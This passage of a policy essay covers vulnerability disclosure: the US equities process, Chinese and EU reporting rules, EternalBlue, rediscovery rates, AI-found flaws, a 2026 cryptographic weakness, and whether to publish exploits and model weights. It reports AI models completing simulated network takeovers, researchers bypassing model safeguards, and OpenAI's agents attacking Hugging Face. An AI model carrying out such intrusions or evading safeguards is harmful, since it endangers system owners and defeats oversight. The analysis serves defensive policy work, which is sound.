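2. Those agencies have five business days to accept or oppose the NSA's recommendation to disclose the flaw or keep it.
3. If they disagree, they have seven business days to talk. A board of officials from about ten departments and agencies then decides, by majority vote if necessary.
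4. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tries to tell the maker within seven business days. If the board keeps the flaw, it reconsiders every year.

On the defensive side, the board considers how many people use the router, how easily someone else could find and exploit the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. It weighs this against the intelligence or criminal evidence the flaw could yield, and whether agencies have another way to get it. It also considers the damage to US companies and alliances if people learned the government had known about the flaw. The charter assigns no weights to these criteria, so two boards could apply them faithfully and reach opposite decisions.

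The government publishes very few figures on these decisions. According to the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were reconsidered cases from earlier years, so officials had withheld at least ten for some time before disclosing them. The office doesn't know how many of the 39 have been patched, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information.

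The appendix doesn't include the number of flaws the government kept secret. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* explains that the intelligence committees in Congress receive a classified report with more numbers, including how many flaws agencies submitted and how many they found but excluded from review. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the 39 disclosed flaws were nearly all of the total or a small fraction. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it didn't say how long it had used them before disclosing them.

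Some flaws never reach the board. In 2016 the FBI paid a contractor to unlock the iPhone of a man who had carried out a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The FBI bought the use of the tool without the technical details, then said it had nothing to submit. Flaws that researchers report to CISA are also exempt, which is more helpful because researchers can use CISA as a go-between without giving other agencies a vote on whether to keep the flaws secret.

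### Duties to report to the state

Since September 2021, China has required companies that supply software or network equipment to report a flaw in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of it, even if they have no patch. The rules also restrict publishing flaws before a patch is available and forbid anyone from sharing unpublished details with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how these reports can reach China's civilian intelligence service.

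In 2021, the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud division for six months because the division had not promptly told it about the Log4Shell vulnerability. One of the division's engineers had found the flaw and reported it to the volunteers who maintained the faulty logging software, which most security researchers would consider exemplary.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also has short deadlines, but applies them to fewer flaws. Since September 11, 2026, a manufacturer that learns that someone is actively exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also tell affected users.

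Because the duty covers only exploited flaws, officials receive far fewer zero-days than the Chinese ministry does, and attackers already know about the ones reported. The reports are still dangerous if other attackers get them, since a flaw may be known to only one group. While the EU was drafting the law, dozens of security experts objected, fearing that intruders would steal the reports or that governments would use them for spying.

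None of these rules requires an American AI developer to tell anyone about the flaws its model finds in another company's software. The European duty falls on the maker of the flawed product, and the VEP applies to the government. Anthropic reports its models' findings to maintainers voluntarily.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in Windows network file sharing. The Washington Post reported that the agency used it for more than five years before telling Microsoft about the flaw. The NSA told the company only when it had reason to think that others had the exploit.

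Microsoft patched the vulnerability that EternalBlue exploits on March 14, 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later. On May 12 someone used it to spread WannaCry, a program that encrypts a victim's files and demands money. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and the National Health Service in England cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. In June a second attack, NotPetya, used EternalBlue among other methods. The White House estimated NotPetya's damage at $10 billion. The Washington Times (2017) reported that the charter for the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) came out later that year amid concern about lost government tools and the attacks that followed.

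Microsoft released the patch 59 days before WannaCry struck, so the hospitals that hadn't installed it share some of the blame. But if the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw five years earlier, far more machines would have had the fix, many of them simply because their owners would have replaced older machines with ones that included it. The intelligence the NSA gathered with EternalBlue in those five years is secret. It may have been extremely valuable, but nobody outside the government can weigh it against the $10 billion in damage.

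### The case for withholding

The White House argued in 2017 that the government needs to "preserve some select capability for action against extremely capable actors" who might otherwise go undetected. As an argument for keeping a particular flaw secret, this depends on several premises:

- *The flaw gives the government something it can't get in another way.* If agencies have a second route into the same target, disclosing the flaw costs them little.
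- *Few of the people the government protects use the product.* A flaw in a radio that only a foreign army buys endangers nobody at home. EternalBlue worked on machines in American and British hospitals.
- *The government can keep the secret.* The NSA couldn't, although it is among the most secretive organisations in the world.
- *Nobody else will find the flaw soon.* Otherwise a rival can use it too, against people whom the government could have protected.

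Supporters of withholding often add that disclosing one flaw barely helps when a program has hundreds. Whether that is true also depends on how often different people find the same flaws. If the NSA's collection overlaps a lot with a rival's, disclosing a flaw will often take it away from both, but if there is little overlap, usually only the NSA will lose it.

### How often two people find the same flaw

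In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits built up between 2002 and 2016. They found that, for a typical collection, other people discover and publicly disclose about 5.7 per cent of the underlying flaws within a year.

Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris published a much higher estimate the same year in *Taking Stock*. They used records of 4,307 flaws in the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. When two people report the same flaw, the project marks one report as a duplicate. From these duplicates, they estimated that 15 to 20 per cent of flaws had at least two independent finders within a year. For Android, the figure reached 20 per cent within 90 days.

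The two studies measured different things. Ablon and Bogart's figure leaves out flaws that rivals found and kept secret, so the true rate of rediscovery may have been higher. The exploits they studied also came from specialists, who may have picked flaws that others were unlikely to notice. Herr and his colleagues studied popular programs that many researchers search, often with the same tools and for a reward. That would make duplicates more common than in the software of an industrial pump, for example. A government should probably use the lower estimate when it considers withholding a flaw in obscure equipment, and the higher one for flaws in phones and browsers.

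If the chance that someone else finds a flaw within a year is *p*, and it stays the same every year, the chance that someone else finds it within *t* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*, so even a small yearly rate adds up. The last row below uses an invented rate.

| Chance per year | Source of the figure | Found by others within three years |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Ablon and Bogart | 16% |
| 15% | Herr and colleagues, low end | 39% |
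| 20% | Herr and colleagues, high end | 49% |
| 50% | Assumption | 88% |

The formula treats all flaws as equally hard to find, but some are harder to find than others. Suppose half the flaws in a collection are certain to become known in the first year and the other half never will. Applying the formula to the first-year rate of 50 per cent gives 88 per cent after three years, but the actual share would still be 50 per cent. If a flaw held by an agency has stayed secret for five years, the agency therefore has some reason to think it is hard to find.

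The formula also omits leaks. If each year an agency has a 3 per cent chance of losing control of an exploit and others have a 5.7 per cent chance of finding the flaw, the chance that the secret gets out within five years is about 36 per cent, compared with 25 per cent from rediscovery alone. The 3 per cent is a guess, but the risk can't be zero, because the NSA lost control of its EternalBlue exploit.

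### What AI search does to the rediscovery rate

Both studies cover a period when people did most of the searching. Many people now expect AI to raise *p* sharply, since anyone with a similar model can search the same code. The assumed 50 per cent shows what would follow if they are right, but nobody has yet measured *p* for flaws that AI models find.

There is some evidence that the rediscovery rate has risen. Niels Provos used older models to rediscover bugs that Mythos had found. His result shows that other systems can find at least some of the same flaws, but not how often they would do so in a year. Uren concludes from it that holding a strong model back for 90 days would achieve less than governments hope.

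Anthropic's OpenBSD result shows how hard it is to estimate a rediscovery rate from one finding. One of a thousand runs found the flaw. If the true chance per run was one in a thousand, a rival who spent about $20,000 on another thousand runs of the same model would have a 63 per cent chance of finding it. But a single success is also consistent with a true chance so low that the rival would almost certainly fail, or so high that the rival would almost certainly succeed. To measure the rate, several teams would have to search the same programs separately and count the flaws they found in common.

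Until someone does this, an agency can judge how easily others could find a flaw by how it found the flaw itself. If a commercial model found it with a simple prompt, the agency should assume others can repeat the search. If an analyst found it using stolen design documents, the older, lower estimates may still apply.

AI also weakens the case for secrecy because software makers can use the same models to fix flaws in their own code. An agency that keeps a flaw for a future operation may lose it to an ordinary update, even if no enemy ever finds it.

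### More flaws than maintainers can fix

Uren reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 271 vulnerabilities after Anthropic gave it access to Mythos Preview. Mozilla has paid staff for this work, but many projects have only one or two volunteers.

The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026), from the security-research project disclose.io, reported in July that Anthropic's Glasswing programme had found 6,202 flaws of high or critical severity in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers had confirmed 90.6 per cent of those they had examined. If that rate held for the rest, nearly 600 of the reports would be false alarms, each taking up maintainers' time. Epoch AI counted roughly 1,500 publicly listed flaws of high or critical severity in June, more than three and a half times the previous monthly record. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they could not keep up.

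Standard disclosure deadlines don't suit a project that receives more valid reports than it can fix in time. Suppose a volunteer project can fix 10 flaws a month and receives 60 valid reports on the same day. After 90 days it has fixed 30, and a strict deadline would mean publishing the other 30 without a patch. If the finder instead sends 10 reports a month, the maintainers can keep up, but the last 10 flaws go unreported for five months, and someone else may find them in that time.

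A longer deadline helps only if the flaws stay secret in the meantime, so the rediscovery rate matters here too. The finder can wait if the rate is low, but if it is high, waiting leaves users exposed to attackers who have found the same flaws, so the maintainers need more help. Google has changed its reward scheme with this in mind. Uren reports that the company now wants concrete proof that a flaw is exploitable and, ideally, a proposed patch.

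Even after a patch is finished, organisations still have to install it. Uren reports that CISA was considering cutting the default deadline for fixing actively exploited flaws in US government systems from three weeks to as little as three days. He supports faster patching but thinks organisations would gain more from basic measures that limit the damage from any flaw. That seems right for a small hospital, which can divide its network into separate parts once but can't test hundreds of urgent updates a month.

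Under the executive order of June 2, 2026, the US Treasury secretary must set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities in consultation with other officials, including the heads of the NSA and CISA, according to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026). AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can choose to take part. The clearinghouse is supposed to keep them from scanning the same software twice, confirm the flaws they find, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches.

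Such an office could measure the rediscovery rate, since it would see when two companies report the same flaw. It could publish that number every quarter without describing any vulnerability. But it would also hold many unpatched flaws, with the NSA among its advisers. Companies have good reason to ask whether the government may exploit the flaws they report. The government could reassure them by giving the clearinghouse the same exemption from the VEP that CISA has.

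### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On December 2, 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography "currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. On the same day, the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to *post-quantum cryptography*, newer methods that should withstand a future quantum computer.

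Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The new post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, don't share them. The companies did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses, so it is unclear whether this was a case of rediscovery.

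The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to publish. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre heard about the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that the centre's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed the discovery was new and valid but would not say which algorithms it affects or whether an attack needs a quantum computer. The head of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, said the company had also received a briefing. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, understands that the outside experts who know the details have promised to keep them secret.

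The public learned that weaknesses exist, that they do not affect the post-quantum standards, and what to install. The companies withheld the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of discovery. No one has published what an attack would cost.

Coordinated disclosure works poorly for a flaw in an algorithm's mathematics because no maker can issue a patch. Programmers have to replace the algorithm in every program, device and certificate that uses it. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish this work on their own systems in the first half of 2027. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030, and US federal agencies have until 2035 to complete the change.

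The NSA is considering security clearances for people who do sensitive research and a "first look" at significant discoveries of this kind, according to two people familiar with the plans cited in a Reuters report, Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The sources said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused such research at the agency's request. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements.

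Giving officials a first look at a discovery would resemble the Chinese reporting rule in one important way, because an agency that might want to use the discovery would get it early. It could even be stricter than the Chinese rule. One source said that some foreign cryptographers might lose the right to read their own work. If officials want early notice, they could at least send the findings to NIST at the same time, since its job is to keep the standards safe.

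### Whether to name the algorithms

The best reason to withhold the name of a vulnerable algorithm is that it would help attackers find the weakness. People may spend years on a problem without knowing whether it has a solution. Once they know that a particular algorithm has a weakness, they can point their own models at it with much more confidence. Users can follow the advice without knowing the name. Hurst (2026) writes in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that nobody has to settle the debate over the affected algorithms to know what to do.

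Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. Her example is a different discovery, Anthropic's findings about lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. In November Anthropic privately showed the findings to several cryptographers, and a review group found no practical break. Anthropic published the work on November 30, after days of alarming rumours. Apart from the rumours, waiting worked well, but the wait was short and ended with full publication. The example supports a delay for expert review much better than open-ended secrecy about a weakness in current systems.

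The advice also seems to be revealing the secret. The NSA published a list of algorithms that operators should look for in their systems. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noticed that it covers 256-bit *elliptic curves*, a kind of cryptography that protects many web connections, but not RSA, an older method. He inferred that these curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Hurst is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred the same alternatives, so the list might have looked the same without any discovery. Matishak and Martin note that the guidance doesn't call any of the listed algorithms broken. But Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, then wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256, a very common curve of this type, was "broken".

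Schneier warned that cryptographers call any algorithm "broken" if it is weaker than expected. The best publicly known attack on P-256 takes about 2^128 steps. A computer that performs 10^18 steps a second would need about 10 million years for a new attack of 2^108 steps, but only two weeks for one of 2^80 steps. A cryptographer could call the curve broken in either case, but a bank would need to react urgently only to the second. People would therefore learn less than they hope from the name of the broken algorithm alone, and a rough estimate of how many steps the attack takes would be just as useful.

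Soghoian worries that people without such facts will rush to replace their systems, which costs more than a planned replacement and can knock important systems offline. Withholding the facts did not prevent alarm. Reuters reports that the December 2 announcement set off a dramatic fall in the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography. A skilled attacker can also read Valsorda's analysis as easily as a defender can. Ordinary administrators have the least information, yet they have to decide which of their systems to replace first.

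The most important consideration is how long a vulnerability can stay secret. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that American labs aren't the only ones doing research. Schneier expects pausing the work to help for only a few months, until open-source models catch up. One of Reuters' sources mentions estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind, though these are for general ability, not cryptography. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts caution about disclosure but argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on her interest in the company.

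If these estimates are even roughly right, others will find the weaknesses years before everyone has replaced the affected algorithms, so officials can't wait for the replacement to finish before they warn the public. They could let NIST name the affected standards and state roughly how much weaker they are, while the companies keep the method secret. This would help attackers somewhat, mostly by confirming a guess that Valsorda published on the first day. A short delay for operators of critical systems would still make sense, provided the government sets an end date.

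## The case for and against publishing exploit code and model weights

People can use exploit code, hacking agents and model weights as soon as they get them, while a vulnerability report can stay secret until a patch exists. Security researchers have long disagreed about whether publishing such tools makes computers safer.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six rules for military ciphers. The second is that a cipher must stay secure even if the enemy captures its design, so only the key has to be secret. An army can replace a key in minutes, but if its security depends on keeping the design of its cipher machines secret, it has to replace every machine once the enemy captures one.

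Kerckhoffs' principle does not require publication, though people often quote it as if it did. In a comment reproduced in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, the security researcher Steve Bellovin points out that Kerckhoffs said neither "publish everything" nor "keep everything secret". *Security by Obscurity*, from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, argues that some secrets are unavoidable, so the important choice is which ones to rely on.

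Kerckhoffs's principle is advice for people who design security systems, whereas an exploit is a tool for breaking into someone else's system. The principle implies that designers should expect attackers to have such tools, but it gives nobody a reason to publish them. It also applies to hospitals and other likely targets. A hospital that is safe only while Anthropic keeps the weights of Mythos secret depends on a secret that nobody can replace after a leak, so it needs better defences whether or not anyone publishes the weights.

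### Swire's model

The American law professor Peter Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, tried to explain why many programmers think openness makes systems safer while soldiers learn that loose lips sink ships. He asks how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, which gives four cases:

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
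| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Publishing a secret helps attackers little if they already know it. Secrecy also protects less when attackers can try repeatedly. A hidden trap at a military base may work well the first time, but attackers can easily probe a firewall thousands of times and learn from each attempt. Swire therefore expects secrecy to be less useful for much of computer security than for armies.

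Aitel (2004), who worked at a security company, argued that computer security differs from physical security in that people notice when someone steals their chair, but may not know that someone has hacked them. If so, defenders often can't tell when a secret has stopped protecting them. In 2012 Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș traced 18 zero-days through records from 11 million computers and found that attackers had used them for an average of 312 days before anyone disclosed them.

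The argument for open source usually applies to defensive tools, such as scanners that look for unpatched machines. Attackers already have scanners, and every administrator who runs a free one benefits. It is harder to decide whether to publish a classifier that screens requests to an AI model, because attackers with their own copy could practise evading it without anyone noticing their failed attempts.

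The effect of publishing a working exploit changes over time. Before a patch exists, defenders can do little with the exploit, so publication mainly helps attackers, as in the military case. Just after the patch is released, administrators can use the exploit to check that the patch works, but attackers no longer have to write their own. Once every scanner detects the flaw and free toolkits include the exploit, publishing it again changes little. AI models that can turn a patch into an exploit may shorten the middle stage. Publication then helps attackers less, but it also helps defenders less if they have the same models.

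Whether to publish a *hacking agent*, a harness with a model in it, depends on the model. A prototype that barely works when researchers publish it may become dangerous with next year's model. Happe and colleagues contrast such agents with Metasploit, a free toolkit that gave many more people access to exploits but offered a curated selection and left its user to choose the target. An agent decides many of its own actions and takes less skill to operate.

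The *weights* of a strong model fall under the information-sharing case because they help both attackers and defenders a lot. Ideally, only defenders would get them. An army can restrict information in roughly this way because it knows who its own people are and can give them orders. Swire thinks disclosure is more useful when the defenders are many strangers whom nobody can reach separately. The defenders who could use the weights fit that description, but publishing the weights also gives them to attackers.

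### The argument for openness

Supporters of openness argue that defenders learn from published attacks, that many readers find more faults than a few, that secrets leak anyway, and that it is dangerous for a few people to control a powerful tool.

There is good evidence that people benefit from learning about weaknesses. In 2003 the researcher Matt Blaze published a flaw in the master-key systems used in many buildings. In *Internet Shield*, Schneier (2003) argued that secrecy stops people from assessing their own risk, and that many customers might have decided against master keys if they had known about the flaw. Published weights can help defenders more directly. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to fend off the attack by OpenAI's agents in July.

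But defenders can learn from attack tools without publishing them. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that defenders need offensive agents to predict how attacks will happen. It proposes restricting those agents to audited practice networks and using the findings to train agents that can only defend.

The evidence that many readers will find flaws in public code is mixed. Readers missed the OpenBSD flaw for decades, but public code helped Andres Freund work out what was wrong with xz. AI should make public review of ordinary software more effective, since searching code now takes much less human patience. The argument for public review is weaker for model weights, because if outsiders find a fault in a published model, its developer can fix the next version but can't change the copies people already have.

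Whether others will soon have the same secret depends on the rediscovery rate for a single flaw and, for an AI model, on how far open-weight developers lag behind the frontier. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates 6 to 7 months for a later model.

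These gaps show that other developers have built comparable models and chosen to publish the weights, not that secrets inevitably leak. A developer that withholds its own weights still gives defenders several months to prepare, as Mozilla did with its early access to Mythos Preview.

The strongest argument for openness is probably that it makes access less dependent on a few countries. The June 2026 export directive cut off businesses and government users in allied countries. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as a hedge, alongside negotiated guarantees of access. They note that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for frontier models, so few governments could build a replacement. A hospital in France that has already downloaded a model's weights can keep using it even if a foreign government tries to cut off access.

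### The argument for restriction

People who favour restriction argue that a developer can't undo a release, that users can remove safeguards, and that many machines stay unpatched long after a fix exists.

The first two premises are hard to dispute for weights. AISI points out that a developer that publishes weights permanently loses the ability to monitor or ban users or withdraw the model. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within hours of the June directive, which would have been impossible if people had already downloaded it. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) adds that investigators would struggle to trace an attack to a particular open-weight model. It also argues that some European commitments, such as monitoring how people use the model, make little sense after release.

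The harm from an irreversible release depends on what it adds to the tools attackers already have, and attackers do use public tools. In 2020 Paul Litvak of the security company Intezer traced 129 free hacking tools through malware samples and published reports. He found users ranging from petty criminals to state-backed groups. They favoured ready-made components and seldom adopted tools that took much expertise to use. If the skill required was what put them off, AI agents that require less of it could spread further. The state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's coding agent in 2025 also used mostly open-source tools, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

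None of this shows that the attackers would have failed without public tools, since some would have bought or written others. Selling a tool only to approved customers doesn't fully prevent misuse either, because criminals can pirate it. In a 2020 survey of more than 10,000 malware control servers, the security company Recorded Future linked about a quarter to Metasploit or Cobalt Strike, a commercial penetration-testing product that is often pirated. Later efforts to remove pirated copies seem to have helped. In 2025 Fortra, which makes Cobalt Strike, reported that unauthorised copies in use had fallen by 80 per cent in two years. Investigators could find many of those copies because they ran on servers connected to the internet, whereas a model running on a criminal's own machine is much harder to find.

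A patch can show attackers where to look for a flaw, even if the researcher publishes nothing. In a 2006 study that used decoy computers, Ashish Arora and colleagues found that releasing a patch for a previously secret flaw caused a spike in attacks, which then declined. Bilge and Dumitraș found that attacks rose by up to 100,000 times after a flaw became public, but they measured the effect of disclosure in general, whether or not anyone published an exploit. These studies don't settle how much harm exploit code does.

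Jay Jacobs and colleagues examined about 76,000 software flaws published between 2009 and 2018, and found evidence of attacks on about 5.5 per cent of them. Flaws with public exploit code were roughly seven times as likely to be exploited as those without it. This is probably partly because researchers and criminals both prefer flaws in popular software. The finding is a good reason to patch flaws with public exploit code first, but it doesn't show that publishing the code caused the attacks.

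For an ordinary exploit, a sensible compromise is to publish the explanation alongside the patch, and the working code some weeks later. Administrators who need the code earlier to test their systems could ask for it privately.

### The audit of hacking-agent research

Academic researchers publish hacking agents too, partly so that others can reproduce their results. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) audits 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that introduce such agents, 35 found through a database search and 19 by following citations to two early papers. It scores each paper on eleven points, including whether the paper discusses misuse, releases code or advises defenders.

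At least 21 of the prototypes (39 per cent) came with public source code. Another six papers included the attack prompts but not the full code. Only four papers reported withholding the code or limiting access to it for security reasons, and 23 didn't mention availability.

Authors generally took more care to protect their own laboratories than to protect the public. Ninety-one per cent of the papers described measures such as isolating the agent from other systems. Fifty-seven per cent acknowledged that someone could misuse the agent, but only eight papers (15 per cent) reported a concrete step to prevent or counter misuse. In four of those, the step was withholding the code or restricting access to it. Only two papers warned that better models would make the agent easier to abuse.

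Happe and Cito also found nine papers in which researchers had bypassed a model's safeguards, and none of the papers mentioned telling the model's developer. Developers can't easily fix a weakness that nobody reports to them.

The audit covers only what researchers wrote, so it may miss precautions they took without mentioning them. It also doesn't trace whether criminals used any of the 21 prototypes. Papers that released code or prompts discussed misuse more often than the others (70 per cent compared with 44 per cent), so publication wasn't simply a sign of carelessness.

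Conferences have started to set stricter ethics requirements. For 2026, USENIX Security, a leading conference, requires papers to include an ethics section that lists either the steps taken to reduce harm or the risks that remain, and it can reject those that don't comply. Happe and Cito doubt that such rules will change much if authors can satisfy them by merely describing a danger. A stronger rule would require authors who release an agent to tell defenders how to detect it, and to report any safeguard bypass to the model's developer before publication.

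### Kimi K3 and its successor

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by British and American government testers, appeared on July 23, so people could read about the model's hacking ability before they could download the weights.

The testers used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model receives a known flaw and must turn it into an exploit, with credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

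In the second test, Kimi K3 made ten attempts to take over the simulated company network, a 32-step attack that Mythos Preview had been the first to complete. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. It took over the whole network once, compared with six and seven times out of ten for the two best closed models. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, so the result shows that Kimi K3 can complete such an attack but not how reliably.

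UK AISI / CAISI called the results preliminary because Kimi K3's hosting arrangements limited them to a small selection of tests. The network had no active defenders. The testers had also switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do, to measure the models' full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. For an ordinary criminal, the gap between Kimi K3 and the American models may therefore have been smaller than the gap in their scores.

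Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. A licence can give the company grounds to sue someone who breaks its terms, but a criminal can ignore it.

The closed models' lead didn't last long. In October, Moonshot AI announced a stronger version in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* and promised to release the weights by November 4. On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the new model matched Mythos 5 on three simulated networks with stronger security than the one used in July. Anyone could download a model that performed as well as Mythos 5 in these tests about five months after Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to trusted partners.

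On one of the networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the full attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. A difference of one success means little. Neither model completed the hardest network, Zero Energy, which OpenAI's two Astra models have solved, so the best closed models are still ahead. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42.

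To make the new model safer to publish, Moonshot measured its ability to write working exploits and reduced it before releasing the weights, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). In principle, this is better than a refusal that users can remove, because the model itself is less able to help an attacker. But the British testers found that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of their tasks and could still take over networks. Their tests show that a developer can't make a model safe by reducing only one hacking skill. They don't show whether Moonshot failed to reduce exploit-writing, since an intruder can also get through a network with stolen passwords and known weaknesses.

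### Code as speech

American courts have limited the government's power to stop people from publishing code. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program. The State Department classed the program as a munition and said he needed a licence. He sued, and a federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. In 1999 an appeals panel held that the licensing system was an unlawful *prior restraint*, or official control over speech before it is published.

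*Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than people often assume, because the appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, and the case ended in 2003 without a final decision on the constitutional question.

*Junger v. Daley* produced a firmer ruling. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for his students. In 2000 a different appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also said that judges must consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. A year later, another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order barring a website from posting it.

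An exploit resembles the DVD program, since people can read it and a computer can run it. A court might allow a narrow ban, such as one on publishing working code for an unpatched flaw in hospital equipment, but would probably reject a ban on discussing the flaw. Weights are further from ordinary speech because people can't read ideas from them as they can from source code. But researchers exchange weights to study them, so a publisher could argue that publishing them is protected speech. The 2025 export control on weights exempted open-weight models and ended before a court could consider the question.

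The government would also face obstacles if it tried to force publication. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it discloses trade secrets that a company gave it under a promise of confidentiality. A developer ordered to publish weights worth billions of dollars could make a similar claim. Confidential inspection is much easier to defend, because the developer keeps its trade secrets.

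Governments could also require publishers to notify officials without requiring their approval, as the US has done for encryption source code. In January 2000, the US government began to let people publish this code without a licence if they sent officials a copy or its internet address by the time of publication. Since 2021, only publishers of code that uses non-standard cryptography have had to give notice.

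A notice rule for weights would need a longer lead time, because officials can't test a model before its release if the weights appear the same day as the notice. The rule might require developers to give testers access 30 days before publication, and allow the government to publish the testers' findings but not to forbid the release. This would raise fewer constitutional problems than licensing and give defenders some warning. American law would have little power over a company in Beijing that publishes its weights there, though such a company might cooperate if it wanted American customers.

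### Staged release and verified users

In a *staged release*, a developer makes a model available gradually and watches for problems. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, an early language model, publishing a small version in February 2019 and the largest in November. By August, two graduate students had built their own copy of the largest version, so the delay was effective for less time than OpenAI had planned.

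Moonshot also staged its releases by offering each model online before publishing its weights. The government testers finished a first assessment of Kimi K3 in that interval, but the British results for Kimi K3.1 Pro came more than a month after the deadline Moonshot had set for publishing the weights. A staged release is useful only if the interval is long enough for testing and the developer is willing to change its plans when the results are bad.

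Developers can also keep the weights private and give some customers fewer restrictions. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals can verify their identity, companies can apply on behalf of their staff, and the safeguards then block less of their security work. De Gregorio suggests that developers publish most of a model but require verification for access to the parts most useful for hacking. He admits that this is difficult, since abilities aren't cleanly separated within the weights.

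The main objection to restricting access is fairness. Happe and Cito note that such schemes divide people into those who may use security capabilities and those who may not, and that someone has to enforce the division. A bank can easily prove its identity, but a student, a freelance tester or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may have no employer to vouch for them. A developer may also exclude entire countries.

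Even accurate vetting can turn away many honest people. Suppose 100,000 people apply, of whom 1,000 are criminals. If the developer rejects 90 per cent of the criminals and 5 per cent of everyone else, it turns away 900 criminals and 4,950 honest applicants, and admits 100 criminals. A right of appeal would help, as would letting open-source projects vouch for their volunteers. Developers should also publish their criteria and rejection rates, so that outsiders can see who is losing access. The same problem arises when governments choose the partners, and their criteria may be secret.

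Anyone the developer rejects can use an open-weight model instead. This makes rejection less unfair to honest applicants, but it also means that vetting mostly delays criminals' access until open-weight models catch up. Kimi K3.1 Pro took about five months to match Mythos 5.

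## Classified testing and secret criteria

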